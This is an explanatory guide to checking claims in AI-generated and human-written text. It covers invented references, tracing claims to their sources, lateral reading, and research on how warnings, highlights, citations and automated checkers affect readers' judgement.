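- Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject a submission, or may allow the authors to revise it if the errors don't affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct.
- The *Review of International Political Economy* bars authors from resubmitting a paper with a fake reference. Its co-editor Alison Johnston rejected 25% of about 100 submissions in January 2026 for this reason.
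- ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had GPTZero screen more than 700,000 citations in submissions for 2026. The software flagged 9,000 for manual checks. The organisers rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations but did not disclose how many.

Part of the disagreement is whether a fake reference counts as misconduct. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) argues that inserting unverified references to nonexistent works is indistinguishable from falsification. The ethicists Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik propose a narrower rule that would treat invented references as misconduct when they serve as data, as in a review that draws its conclusions from the papers it lists. Their rule is easier to justify for an accident like the one in the dental paper, but it would still cover a cost-effectiveness analysis based on made-up studies.

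Both approaches mainly address references that don't exist. Aaron Tay, a university librarian in Singapore, found that research tools almost never invent references if they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. These tools can still cite a real paper for a claim it does not support, and checking that the paper exists will not catch this error. In recent audits of citation support, this error was more common than invented references.

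## How should a reader check a specific claim?

A reader can check a specific claim by finding the document in which the fact first appeared and comparing the relevant passage closely with the claim. This is much more useful than rereading the claim to see whether it sounds right. In 2026, Anthropic interviewed 129 people, mostly experienced users, about how they check Claude's work. About half described comparing it with something outside the chat, such as a source document, their own data or another person's opinion. The most common obstacle they named was not knowing enough about the subject.

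A fixed procedure helps with this obstacle, because comparing a sentence with its source usually takes less expertise than judging it from memory.

1. Split the text into claims.
2. Rank the claims by how much an error would cost and how likely one is.
3. Confirm that the cited source exists.
4. Open the source and find the relevant passage.
5. Check that the passage supports the claim, with the same population, date, unit and strength.
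6. If the source took the fact from somewhere else, go back to the original.
7. Recalculate any figures.
8. Look for newer or contrary evidence.

### Choosing what to check

A reader who checks a whole sentence at once can easily confirm one part and overlook another. "Harrow Foods raised its prices because wheat became more expensive" contains three claims: the company raised its prices, wheat became more expensive, and the second change caused the first. *DecMetrics* (2025), a paper on software that splits text into claims like these, warns that the separate claims can be true and still misrepresent the original. That would happen here if the reader checked both price increases but not whether one caused the other. The reader's list of claims therefore needs to keep words such as "because", "only", "may" and "on average".

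Few people have time to check every claim equally carefully, so it makes sense to start where an error would do the most harm. Suppose a sales figure has a 10% chance of being wrong, and acting on a wrong figure would cost £50,000. The expected loss is £5,000. If the company's founding date has a 30% chance of being wrong, but an error would cost only £100 to correct, the expected loss is £30. The reader should check the sales figure first, even though the date is more likely to be wrong.

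These probabilities are guesses, but research offers some guidance. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models with short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models made things up more often about the real works than about the invented ones, where they more often declined to answer. In longer answers, they made more mistakes about what a source contained than about whether it existed. Obscure facts and precise details from inside a document therefore deserve more suspicion than well-known facts and titles.

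### From the citation to the passage

Invented references often combine real names, journals and title words, so a reader should check that the title, authors, year and publication belong to the same work. For a research paper, the reader can search for the exact title and enter the DOI at doi.org.

In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for 300 references on intensive care for brain conditions, with web search turned off. Of these, 85 matched no publication and another 80 had errors such as a wrong author or page number. Among the 85 invented references, 46 had no DOI or PubMed number, and three had one that worked. A missing identifier is a reason for suspicion, although 14% of the accurate references also lacked one. A reader who finds a working identifier still has to compare the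 page it leads to with the reference.

A dead web link may be invented, or it may once have led to a real page. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, can help a reader tell which. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested links from ten models and research agents and found that between 5% and 18% did not work. Between 3% and 13% had no archived copy either and probably never existed. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's Deep Research did have an archived copy, which a reader could open instead. The archive misses some real pages, so a missing copy does not prove that a link is invented.

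After finding a cited source, the reader still needs to open it and check that it supports the claim. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search gave a faulty reference for 7.0% of the claims that Fan and colleagues checked, but the content of 29.5% lacked support. For GPT-5.2 with web search, the figures were 6.4% and 51.6%. One AI answer contained a mistake that checking the title would not have revealed. It correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the questions had to have answers that do not change over time.

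A reader can find the passage in a long document by searching first for the figure and then for the main terms, since a source may give "one in six" where the report has 17%. Tables, footnotes and appendices often contain details that are missing from the summary. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to quote the exact passage behind each claim, with a link or page number, and to label anything from its general knowledge "unsourced". This makes the passage easier to find, but the reader should still look it up, because a model can invent a quotation.

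Finally, the passage has to support this particular claim. Suppose a source contains the sentence "In 2019, 40% of British bakeries expected to raise their prices." Each of the following claims changes one detail, so the source no longer supports it.

| What changed | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|
| Population | In 2019, 40% of British food companies expected to raise their prices. |
| Date | This year, 40% of British bakeries expect to raise their prices. |
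| Unit | In 2019, British bakeries expected to raise their prices by 40%. |
| Strength | In 2019, 40% of British bakeries raised their prices. |

Language models often broaden a finding when they summarise research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalisation that human summaries had.

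The paper overstates its result by describing it as "nearly five times more likely", because 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 10% of the human summaries contained a broad generalisation, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 35% of the models' summaries did, or three and a half times the human rate.

### How often people misquote their sources

People misquoted sources long before chatbots. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations, almost all from before ChatGPT's release. A quotation here means any claim an author attributes to a source, whether verbatim or paraphrased.

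An estimated 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way, and 8.0% had major errors, which usually means that the source did not support the claim at all. In one early example, a paper said that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. Minor errors include writing "42 patients" when the source described "42 abscesses in 40 patients". Results varied so widely that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Error rates have not clearly changed since the 1980s.

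Research agents appear to do worse. In the PwC test, at least 23% of claims from each OpenAI, Anthropic and Google model lacked support in the cited pages. The comparison is rough because software judged the agents' citations, people judged the medical ones, and the subjects were different. Documents written by people need checking too. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* quotes a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, that reference numbers may be "no more than the trappings of credibility".

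### Going back, recalculating and updating

These human errors are the main reason to trace a claim to its primary source, the document in which someone first reported it. Suppose each retelling has a one-in-six chance of adding an error, and nobody corrects any. After three retellings, the claim has a (5/6)³ chance of still being right, or about 58%. Many researchers therefore consider it an error in itself to cite a review article for another team's finding. The primary source is usually a report by the people who collected the data, or an official record such as a company's accounts.

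Claims can also change inside a single AI system. Many research agents consist of several models that search, take notes and write. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors in three such systems to the step that introduced them. The coordinating model's mistakes were mostly about citations, such as omitting them or giving too few. If a cited page does not support a claim, another page the agent read might, so a failed citation is a reason to search further before calling the claim false.

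Recalculating figures catches mistakes that can occur even when every number comes from a good source. Growth is the change divided by the starting value, so a rise from £50 million to £54 million is 4/50, or 8%. A common mistake is to divide by the final value, which gives 7.4%. A reader can also check that shares add up to 100%, that totals match the sum of their parts and that millions have not become billions.

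A claim can match its source and still be out of date. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) estimated that 25.4% of quotations in medical journals were wrong. A report that cites this figure today is faithful to the paper, but the same researchers have since published a lower estimate of 16.9%. The difference comes from a change in method, not from authors becoming more careful. When the researchers applied their new method to the 28 older studies, they got 17.0%.

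A reader who searches for newer work should also look for evidence against the claim. Someone who cited only the 2010 study of concrete wording, for example, would describe it correctly but miss the two larger replications that found little or no effect. Adding "replication", "criticism", "correction" or "retraction" to a search often turns up this kind of evidence.

### Judging an unfamiliar source

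Sometimes a passage supports the claim, but the reader does not know whether to trust its publisher. Professional fact-checkers then use lateral reading, which means leaving the page to see what others say about the organisation behind it.

For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. One site belonged to the American College of Pediatricians, which, despite its name, has at most about 500 members. It split from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000, over adoption by same-sex couples. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created another of the sites, minimumwage.com, along with the seemingly independent research institute that appeared to run it.

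| Group | Average score on the College's site (0 to 2) | Average score on minimumwage.com (0 to 4) | Average time to find the institute behind minimumwage.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 2.0 | 3.3 | 51 seconds |
| Historians | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Students | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 minutes 18 seconds |

The scores for minimumwage.com are from before the researchers told slower participants to look for a sponsor. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for its name, and understood its position in under two minutes. The historians were skilled readers, but most never looked into the organisation behind the page. Seven of the ten pointed to the article's references as a sign of credibility, though one reference was to an online dictionary and two were to Yahoo News blogs.

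The study was small, and the researchers chose sites with misleading names or hidden backers, where lateral reading should help most. Teaching lateral reading has more modest effects. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of training in judging sources. The average effect size was 0.42 for all kinds of training and 0.55 for lateral reading. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.55 means a randomly chosen trained person would outscore an untrained one about 65% of the time. The difference between lateral reading and the other methods was not statistically clear, and results varied so much that a new study might find no benefit.

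Other trials had similar results. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* reports that students across an urban school district became better at judging online content after lessons in lateral reading. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports small immediate gains in a trial with 2,666 German adults. Two weeks later, the untrained group had also improved, and there was no clear difference between the groups.

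Consulting other sources seems to work better than looking for suspicious features in the text. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* compared both approaches in an experiment with 1,336 people. Those who learned to look for suspicious features, such as odd formatting, became more sceptical of both true and false news, while those who learned to consult outside sources believed more of the true news and less of the false.

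Searching online can also mislead readers. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to judge popular news articles, most of them within days of publication. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search online made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false article as true. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated a false article as false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated one as true changed their answer to false.

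The effect occurred mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. Unreliable sites often copy distinctive phrases from one another, so searching for those phrases returns more unreliable sites. A reader can reduce this risk by searching in neutral words and by counting ten pages that repeat one press release as a single source. For most business claims, checking an official record directly is better than a general search.

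### Checks for different kinds of claim

The best record depends on the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Statistic | The national statistics office, Eurostat or the OECD, or the original survey's tables |
| Quotation | A recording, full transcript or complete original text |
| Citation | doi.org, Crossref or PubMed, then the Retraction Watch Database |
| Company financials | Audited accounts, in EDGAR for companies listed in the US or Companies House for British companies |
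| Law or regulation | legislation.gov.uk, EUR-Lex or the US eCFR, and the regulator's or court's own website |
| Causal finding | The full paper and, for a medical trial, ClinicalTrials.gov or the World Health Organization's registry search |
| Forecast | The forecaster's full report and earlier forecasts |

A reader checking a statistic should find out who counted what, where and when. "Unemployment" can mean people who are looking for work or people who claim a benefit, and a reported rise in sales may or may not be adjusted for inflation. Statistics offices also revise their first estimates, so a figure that was current in March may be out of date by September. If the statistic comes from a survey, the reader should also check how many people answered and how the researchers chose them.

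A reader should check the sentences around a quotation, because the speaker may be describing someone else's view or may add a condition in the next sentence. The reader should also confirm the speaker and date. If the original was in another language, the text should note that the quotation is a translation. A search of the full judgment would have shown that the court quotation in Deloitte's Australian report was made up.

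After confirming that a cited paper exists and supports the claim, the reader should check whether it has been retracted or replaced by a newer version. Journals sometimes retract papers because of errors or misconduct, but copies often stay online. The Retraction Watch Database lists retractions in all fields, and PubMed marks retracted medical papers. A preprint may have a later published version with different results.

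Claims about company figures often go wrong by confusing two correct numbers that measure different things. Revenue is not profit, and a company's "adjusted" profit leaves out costs that its statutory profit includes. The figures may cover the whole group or one subsidiary, and a financial year may end in March or June. Companies sometimes restate the previous year's results, so a reader should calculate growth from two figures in the same set of accounts.

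For a legal claim, a reader should check the wording and also whether the text is a proposal or a law, whether it is in force yet, which country it applies to and whether anyone has amended it. A summary may also omit an exemption for small companies or a transition period. For a court decision, the reader should look for a later appeal. If money or liability depends on the answer, a lawyer should confirm it, since the text of a statute does not always show how courts apply it.

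A reader can check a causal finding by looking at how the researchers ruled out other explanations. If they assigned people to groups at random, a later difference between the groups is good evidence of an effect. If they only observed that two things went together, as in Anthropic's data on how often users check facts, "linked to" may be accurate but "caused" is too strong. A trial registry shows which outcome the researchers planned to measure, so a reader can see whether the paper emphasises a different one.

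A reader checking a forecast for 2030 can confirm that the forecaster made it, when, under what conditions and with what range of uncertainty, but nobody can confirm today that it is true. It also helps to know how accurate the forecaster's earlier forecasts were and whether the forecaster sells something to the industry whose growth they predict.

### Six claims in a market report

The next paragraph is from an invented report about an invented company, Pellworth Software. The medical review in it is real.

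> Pellworth Software, which employs 90 people, had revenue of £15 million in 2025. Its operating margin rose by 4% that year. According to Baethge and Jergas, one in six references in medical papers is invented. Pellworth's chief executive told a trade magazine that the company "will double its sales to publishers by 2028". The British market for reference-checking software will reach £100 million by 2030.

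The five sentences contain six main claims. An investor thinking of buying the company would check the revenue, margin and market size first, and the number of employees last.

| Claim | What the record shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pellworth employs 90 people | 90 in the 2023 accounts, 140 in the 2025 accounts | Update the figure and add the year |
| Revenue was £15 million in 2025 | £15 million in the audited accounts | Keep |
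| Operating margin rose by 4% | 10% in 2024 and 14% in 2025 | Write "4 percentage points" |
| One in six medical references is invented | About one in six quotations contains an error | Rewrite the sentence |
| The company "will double its sales" | The interview has "we hope to double our sales" | Restore the exact words |
| The market will reach £100 million by 2030 | A press release gives the figure without a method | Name the forecaster, or delete |

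The operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue. Pellworth made an operating profit of £1.2 million on revenue of £12 million in 2024, a margin of 10%, and £2.1 million on £15 million in 2025, a margin of 14%. The margin therefore rose by 4 percentage points, which is 40% of its starting value. A rise of 4% would have taken it to only 10.4%.

The sentence about medical papers would pass a quick check, because the review exists and its abstract contains a figure close to one in six. But that figure is the share of claims that misrepresent a source, including minor errors, and the source is usually real. An investor who believed the sentence would greatly overestimate the demand for software that detects invented references.

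The staff figure was true in 2023, so a search could easily turn up an old page that seems to confirm it. The forecast is harder to check because the press release advertises a study that the investor would have to buy. But the release puts the market at £40 million in 2025, so reaching £100 million by 2030 would take growth of about 20% a year. The investor can compare this with suppliers' recent sales growth.

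### When a spot check is enough

Suppose a report contains 40 claims and two of them are wrong. A reader who checks ten at random will probably find neither. The chance that all ten are right is:

38/40 × 37/39 × … × 29/31 ≈ 56%

The chance of finding at least one error is therefore only about 44%.

| Claims checked, out of 40 | Chance of finding at least one error | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|
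| 5 | 24% | 1% |
| 10 | 44% | 6% |
| 20 | 76% | 24% |
| 30 | 94% | 56% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

This assumes that the reader recognises every error in the claims they check, so the real chances are lower. Finding no errors in a sample is also only weak evidence that the rest of a report is accurate. Even if nine of the 40 claims were wrong, ten random checks would miss all nine about 5% of the time.

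Random sampling is better for estimating an error rate than for confirming that a document has no errors. An editor can check ten claims in a long draft to decide whether the draft is worth correcting. If four are wrong, it probably needs rewriting from its sources. A company that wants to know how accurate its reports are can sample claims from many of them. If 300 random claims contain no errors, the overall error rate is probably below about 1%. The sample has to be random because claims that look suspicious or are easy to check may not represent the others.

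Every claim is worth checking when a single error could cause serious harm, as with a drug dose, a legal deadline or a figure in a prospectus. Every claim is also worth checking when the document is short or a sample has turned up a serious error. For most long reports, a reader can sensibly check all the claims that affect the decision and a random sample of the rest. If one claim from a source is wrong, the reader should check every other claim that relies on that source.

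Checking claims fully takes longer than a quick read, but it may take less time than people expect. Two postgraduate students working for Fan and colleagues needed around ten hours to extract and check just over 120 claims about research papers. At that rate, about five minutes per claim, a report with 40 claims would take a little over three hours. Checking a revenue figure against a set of accounts should be much quicker than reading an unfamiliar paper.

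### If a claim cannot be verified

A claim may be true even if a reader finds no evidence for it. Professional annotators in the Japanese study could not settle 29% of the claims they checked. Some facts are behind a paywall, in a private database or in a document that nobody has put online.

The reader should first ask the author where the claim came from. If the author is a language model, searching independently is better than asking again in the same chat. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in its later answers.

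If no source turns up, an unimportant claim can be cut. An important one can sometimes be replaced with a weaker version that the evidence supports, such as "sales rose" instead of an exact percentage. If only one organisation makes the claim, the text should name the organisation and mention any interest it has in the answer. Adding "reportedly" or "it is believed" does not help, because readers still cannot tell who reported or believes the claim. A claim that has to stay in without a source should be plainly labelled, for example with "we could not verify this figure".

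The investor can also work out whether the missing fact matters. If buying Pellworth would be profitable even in a market that stayed at £40 million, they do not need the forecast. If the purchase makes sense only in a £100 million market, they should pay for the full study and examine its method, or base their offer on a smaller market.

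## Which tools and warnings help readers check?

Aids help readers check best when they lead to good evidence, such as relevant sources and accurate highlights. Explanations from an AI model often make readers accept more answers, right or wrong, and general warnings help only a little. Automated checkers can catch nearly all planted errors if they have the right source document, but miss most errors without it.

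### Better judgement or just more trust

A tool or warning can change how many claims a reader accepts without helping them tell true claims from false ones. Suppose a reader judges every claim in a report with 80 true claims and 20 false ones.

| Reader | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Right judgements | Gap between the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 64 (80%) | 12 (60%) | 72 | 20 points |
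| More trusting | 76 (95%) | 15 (75%) | 81 | 20 points |
| More suspicious | 48 (60%) | 8 (40%) | 60 | 20 points |
| Better at telling them apart | 64 (80%) | 4 (20%) | 80 | 60 points |

The more trusting reader judges the most claims correctly, but only because most of the claims are true. That reader also accepts 15 false claims, compared with 4 for the reader who can tell true claims from false ones. A study that measures only trust, or only overall accuracy, can therefore make a poor aid look good.

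### Warnings and hedges

A general warning can slightly improve judgement. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 Americans answers from GPT-3.5. Each person rated the accuracy of 18 answers from 1 to 5, of which six were accurate, six contained small inventions and six contained glaring ones. For example, the accurate answer about the sun's colour in space was white, and the false ones were pale violet and neon green. For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

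The warning lowered the average rating from 3.29 to 3.13 for answers with small inventions and from 2.56 to 2.30 for answers with glaring ones. Ratings of accurate answers stayed at about 4.0, so the warning didn't simply make people suspicious of everything. People who saw it still rated answers with small inventions above the middle of the scale. GPT-3.5 had made up the errors on request, and a model's accidental errors may be harder to notice.

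Most chatbots already warn readers that their answers may be wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) notes that people often accept wrong answers anyway.

A hedge is a more specific kind of warning because it applies to a single answer. Villavicencio and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and others in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Hedges can help only if the model uses them when it is more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues studied wording of this kind, matched to the model's confidence.

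### Highlighting or hiding doubtful passages

Highlights can show readers which sentences to check. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, gave 12 people AI answers about the internal documents of invented companies. GPT-5 had already marked sentences in the answers that the documents contradicted or did not support. The participants could open the documents and had five minutes to answer three quiz questions about each case.

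Participants got 78% of the quiz questions right with no highlighting, 84% with one highlight colour, and 88% with separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences. Adding written reasons for the highlights brought no measurable benefit (87%), although participants tended to rank that version as the most useful. They opened the documents less often with the reasons, about 9 times per 20 cases compared with 12, but this difference was not statistically clear.

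Wrong highlights may cancel the benefit. In a follow-up, the researchers reversed the labels in half the cases. Participants got 79% of the questions right in those cases and 90% in the others. The two sets used different questions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

Highlighting did not help in a larger experiment. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) gave 148 IBM employees short biographies written by ChatGPT. On average, 43% of the facts in them were wrong. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

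| What participants saw | Right judgements |
|---|---|
| Original text | 78% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 66% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 78% |
| Doubtful parts removed | 86% |
| Doubtful parts made vaguer | 90% |

The only statistically clear differences were between highlighting the doubtful parts and the two methods that hid them. The result for highlighting is puzzling, because human annotators had labelled the facts, and anyone who rejected the highlighted ones should have done well. Do and Geyer mention an earlier study in which people were confused about why an AI would highlight its own mistakes. Perhaps some of Do and Geyer's participants also didn't see the colour as a reason to reject a statement.

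Hiding doubtful details is riskier when software labels them, because it makes more mistakes than human annotators. If it wrongly labels the figure in "Revenue rose 8%" as doubtful and shortens the sentence to "Revenue rose", the reader loses a correct figure and may never know. Highlighting the figure instead lets the reader check it.

Some highlights show only how unsure the model was of each word. Villavicencio and colleagues tested these with 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of an AI model that had answered four of them correctly. Participants who saw uncertain words in red trusted the AI more than those who saw plain text. Agreement with the AI rose from 83% to 89% when it was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong, so participants' accuracy stayed at about 65%.

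Word probabilities are a poor guide to errors because they also reflect choices of wording. When either "rose" or "increased" would fit, a model gives each word a lower probability, even though both state the same fact.

Another group saw a diagram of the AI's reasoning with an uncertainty score for each step. They searched the web for about 25% of the questions, compared with 34% for the plain-text group, and were no more accurate. People may check less themselves when an aid makes an answer look already checked.

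### Sources and explanations

Citations can raise trust even when they are irrelevant. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with random ones from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust about as much as five. Random citations also raised trust, but less than relevant ones.

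Participants checked the citations for 9.8% of the answers that had them, and checking meant only hovering over a citation to see its web address. Hovering still seems to have been enough to expose many of the random citations. When people had checked random citations, their trust averaged 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. The experiment did not measure whether anyone became better at spotting wrong answers.

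In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

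| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

People with no aid accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. These sources were all real and mostly accurate, which readers cannot assume about an assistant's citations.

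The best combination depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, people judged 52.6% of answers correctly with sources alone and 51.5% with both aids. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, they would judge 69% correctly with sources alone and 74% with both aids. They would still accept more of the wrong answers with both aids.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people reached the right answer only 37% of the time if they had opened a source, and 24% if they had not. More careful people may be more likely to open sources, so opening them may not explain the whole difference.

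Contradictions within an answer can also reveal errors. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that over two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People answered correctly 30% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 17% when it was consistent. This comparison is rougher than the others because the explanations were for different questions. Still, looking for contradictions takes little effort.

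#### Arguments for both answers

A reader can also ask an AI model to argue for each possible answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people and an early OpenAI model. Each person and the model discussed four difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Half the participants first read an argument for each answer.

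People who read both arguments got 73% of the questions right, compared with 69% for the others, but the study found no clear overall benefit. The model was right 75% of the time on its own, so people would have done at least as well by always accepting its answer. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, although this result came from an unplanned analysis. The arguments also made people's confidence a less accurate guide to whether they were right.

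In a second study, participants researched GPT-4's answers online, and half also got structured guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

### How automated fact-checkers work

An automated fact-checker usually works in three steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** A language model splits the text into separate claims.
2. **Retrieve evidence.** A program searches the web or a set of documents for passages about each claim.
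3. **Judge support.** A model compares each claim with the passages and labels it as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from the evidence.

Each step can fail. Suppose a draft contains the sentences "Harrow Foods opened its Leeds factory in 1987. It now makes half of the company's bread." If the program extracts the second sentence on its own, the claim no longer identifies the factory. The search may find an article from ten years ago, or a web page that copied the draft. The judging model may count "Harrow plans to make half of its bread in Leeds" as support, although that sentence describes only a plan. If each step works for 95% of claims and the failures are independent, all three work for only about 86%.

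A checker does much better when it is given the right document than when it has to search for it. In the experiment by Kamei and colleagues, GPT-5 compared 605 sentences with the source documents. It flagged all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. This was a fairly easy test, because GPT-5 had also written the text and the researchers had planted the errors.

#### Checking without evidence

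Models are much less reliable when they check a text from memory. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) studied this at Nikkei, the Japanese newspaper publisher, in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*. Of the 234 published corrections they examined, 121 involved a wrong word and 79 a wrong number, such as 2 tons instead of 20,000. They then introduced similar errors into other Nikkei articles and asked GPT-5.4 to mark the wrong words without looking anything up.

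They scored the results with three measures. Precision is the share of marked words that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong words that the model marks. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5.4 had a precision of 78.7% and a recall of 38.8%, so its F1 was 52.0%. About four in five of the words it marked as wrong were wrong, but it missed about three in five of the errors. F1 is more informative than an ordinary average because it stays low if either measure is low. If 1% of the words in a text were wrong, a checker that marked every word would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 1%. The ordinary average would be about 50%, but the F1 would be 2%.

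GPT-5.4 was best at finding errors that clashed with the surrounding text. It was also fairly good at catching wrong units and missing zeros, which often produce absurd results, such as giving the record for the heaviest person as 635 grams. It did much worse on errors that required knowledge of the world to spot.

Its F1 was only 16.9% on 147 errors from Nikkei's real corrections. These errors had got past the newspaper's staff, so they were probably harder to notice than random replacements. The texts were all in Japanese, and some errors involved characters that sound alike, so results in English may differ. Still, when a model with no access to sources finds no errors in a draft, that is weak evidence that the draft is accurate.

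### Asking a model to check an answer

Many people ask the assistant whether its answer is right. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that self-checking helped identify wrong answers in some settings but was unstable in others, depending on the model and sometimes on the wording of the request. A model may identify weak reasoning but still fail "to detect that a fluent answer is false".

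More specific instructions can help a little. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models checked their solutions to reasoning problems. When they first wrote separate questions about individual facts and steps, the share of errors they caught rose from 55% to 59%, with no increase in false alarms.

A sufficiently capable second model can catch errors that the first one misses. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check difficult mathematical solutions. Gemini was worst at catching errors in its own work. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest checker of the three, could not identify errors in the stronger models' solutions. Newer models have replaced all three, but it still makes sense to use a checker at least as strong as the writer.

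Different models can share the same biases. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier research in which AI judges mostly agreed with people but also favoured their own answers and were influenced by an answer's length and position. It also says that self-correction is unreliable without outside feedback. A second model that can read the source document is therefore a better check than one that only reads the answer.

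Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question can catch some errors. If a model guesses a birthday at random, two guesses will agree only about once in 365 attempts, so disagreement is a useful warning. If it has learned the wrong date, it may give that date every time. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, especially for common misconceptions. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, withholding inconsistent answers reduced errors but also removed some correct answers.

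### Convincing explanations from a checker

An AI model's explanation can lead readers to accept a wrong answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had only an explanation by an AI model.

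| Aid | Seconds per right judgement | Right judgements | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it if exactly 30% of each group's answers were wrong. The groups' overall accuracy did not clearly differ, but the explanation group was clearly worse at spotting wrong answers. Like the more trusting reader in the invented example, that group did reasonably well overall only because most answers were right.

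The researchers told this group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But they had instructed the model to justify each answer, though it sometimes produced arguments against wrong ones. A more neutral checker might mislead fewer people. However, people often ask assistants leading questions, such as "Why is this right?", and may get similarly one-sided explanations.

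Access to evidence may protect readers from being misled. *Show me the evidence* (Warren and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI fact-checker that gave a verdict on a claim and stated its certainty. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the uncertainty. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these explanations did not make people rely on the AI too much, and people often used the evidence to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the explanation group could not open the article, which may be why they missed so many errors.

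### Choosing an aid

The best aid depends on the task and on what evidence is available.

| Task | Useful aid | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Check a summary against its source | A checker that has the whole document and marks contradicted and unsupported sentences separately | Read the passage behind each mark, and look in the document for important omissions |
| Check an answer with citations | Links to the exact passages | Open the passages and compare them with the claims |
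| Check a draft with no sources | A model that looks for contradictions, odd units and missing zeros | Find sources for the important claims, including those the model did not mark |
| Check an obscure name or date | The same question in several new chats | Look up the answer even if the replies agree |
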